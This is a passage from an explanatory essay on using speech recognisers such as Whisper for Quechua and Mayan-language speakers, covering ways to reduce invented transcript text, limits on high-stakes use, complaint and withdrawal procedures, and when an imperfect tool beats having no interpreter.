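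The simplest **filter for invented text** skips audio without speech, but *Calm-Whisper* notes that one popular speech detector correctly classified only 61% of recordings in a set of everyday noises. Barański and colleagues collected phrases that Whisper often invents and removed them from finished transcripts, which lowered the word error rate. Such a list can also delete a real "thank you", and one made from other languages won't contain phrases invented in Quechua. Aparin and colleagues adjusted Whisper's internal activity, which cut the rate of invented text on non-speech audio from 86.88% to 27.33% with a small loss of accuracy on speech. *Calm-Whisper* reports a cut of more than 80% with no such loss. Neither method eliminates the problem, and simpler CTC decoders, which tie each letter to a slice of sound, are less prone to it.

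**Refusing high-stakes uses** works best when the service enforces the refusal. Context reported that OpenAI's policies in 2023 barred the use of its tools for high-risk government decisions on migration and law enforcement, but such a rule works only if users obey it. A team can build a service that can't transcribe testimony, consent to surgery or an answer that could cut off someone's benefits. Often a simpler alternative is enough. The trooper in Pennsylvania had a consent form in Spanish in his car and didn't use it. For people who don't read, a fluent speaker of each variety can record the same explanation once.

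**Complaint routes** have to accept speech in the caller's own language, or the people with the worst problems can't use them. Many won't complain anyway, particularly if they blame themselves for the errors. Cunningham and colleagues recommend also counting abandoned calls and repeated corrections, and logging what the operator repaired. With the callers' permission, a fluent speaker could listen to a random sample of calls each month to catch mistakes that nobody noticed.

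Withdrawing the service is the last resort, and is possible only if the clinic has another way to answer calls. An operator that has dismissed its interpreters will find reasons to keep a bad recogniser. The team should write down in advance what would trigger withdrawal, such as a dangerous error in a dosage or a much higher failure rate for one language variety than for the others, and give somebody outside the development team the power to order a withdrawal.

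### When an imperfect tool is better than no service

The case for accepting errors is strongest where people now get no interpreter at all. In the 2019 fiscal year, Becker reports, the US immigration agency ICE received 47 requests for interpreters of Garifuna, a language of Central America's Atlantic coast, and met none. WRAL's *Anyone speak K'iche' or Mam?* describes a speaker of Q'anjob'al, a Mayan language, whose asylum hearing was postponed by more than a year because there was no interpreter. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported on a Mayan-language speaker with a hearing problem who spent two months in detention in 2025 without an interpreter. In March of that year President Trump had revoked the order that required federal agencies to provide language help. An in-person interpreter costs about $250 an hour in San Francisco.

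According to Becker's figures, 83% of K'iche' speakers, 86% of K'anjob'al speakers and 87% of Q'eqchi' speakers lost their asylum cases between 2000 and mid-2025, against 74% of Spanish speakers and 58% of all applicants. Language can't explain all of these differences. Mam speakers lost only 50% of their cases, largely because many of them live near Oakland and go before the unusually favourable San Francisco court. Lawyers matter too, and only 39% of Q'eqchi' speakers had one, compared with 79% of Mandarin speakers, according to Mission Local. But one man's history suggests that the right interpreter can make a difference. In 2007 Victor Garcia Garcia, a K'iche' speaker, had only a Spanish interpreter, didn't ask for asylum and was deported. After he returned in 2015, he had K'iche' interpreters and won protection.

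A lack of service is often the result of a decision about money. Becker cites the scholar Sonya Rao, who found that companies create many interpreter shortages by refusing to pay market rates, and that many Indigenous interpreters are easy to find. A cheap recogniser gives an agency another reason not to look for them. It can also hide the lack of an interpreter. An appeal court can see from the record that a hearing had no interpreter, but a fluent transcript full of errors makes it look as though the person had their say.

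Each argument is right in different situations. Suppose that of 100 callers with little Spanish, 60 now give up. With a recogniser, 75 might finish their call correctly, 20 might be transferred to staff, and 5 might get a wrong result without knowing it. If the result is the day of an appointment, the recogniser is a great improvement, because the 5 can come back. If it is the dose of a medicine, the 5 may be worse off than with no service. The comparison also fails if the clinic pays for the recogniser by dismissing its only nurse who speaks Quechua.

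A clinic in Puno could start with calls where a mistake is easy to correct. The system could record the caller's village and the day they want to come, repeat both aloud, and pass any call about symptoms or medicines to a Quechua-speaking nurse.
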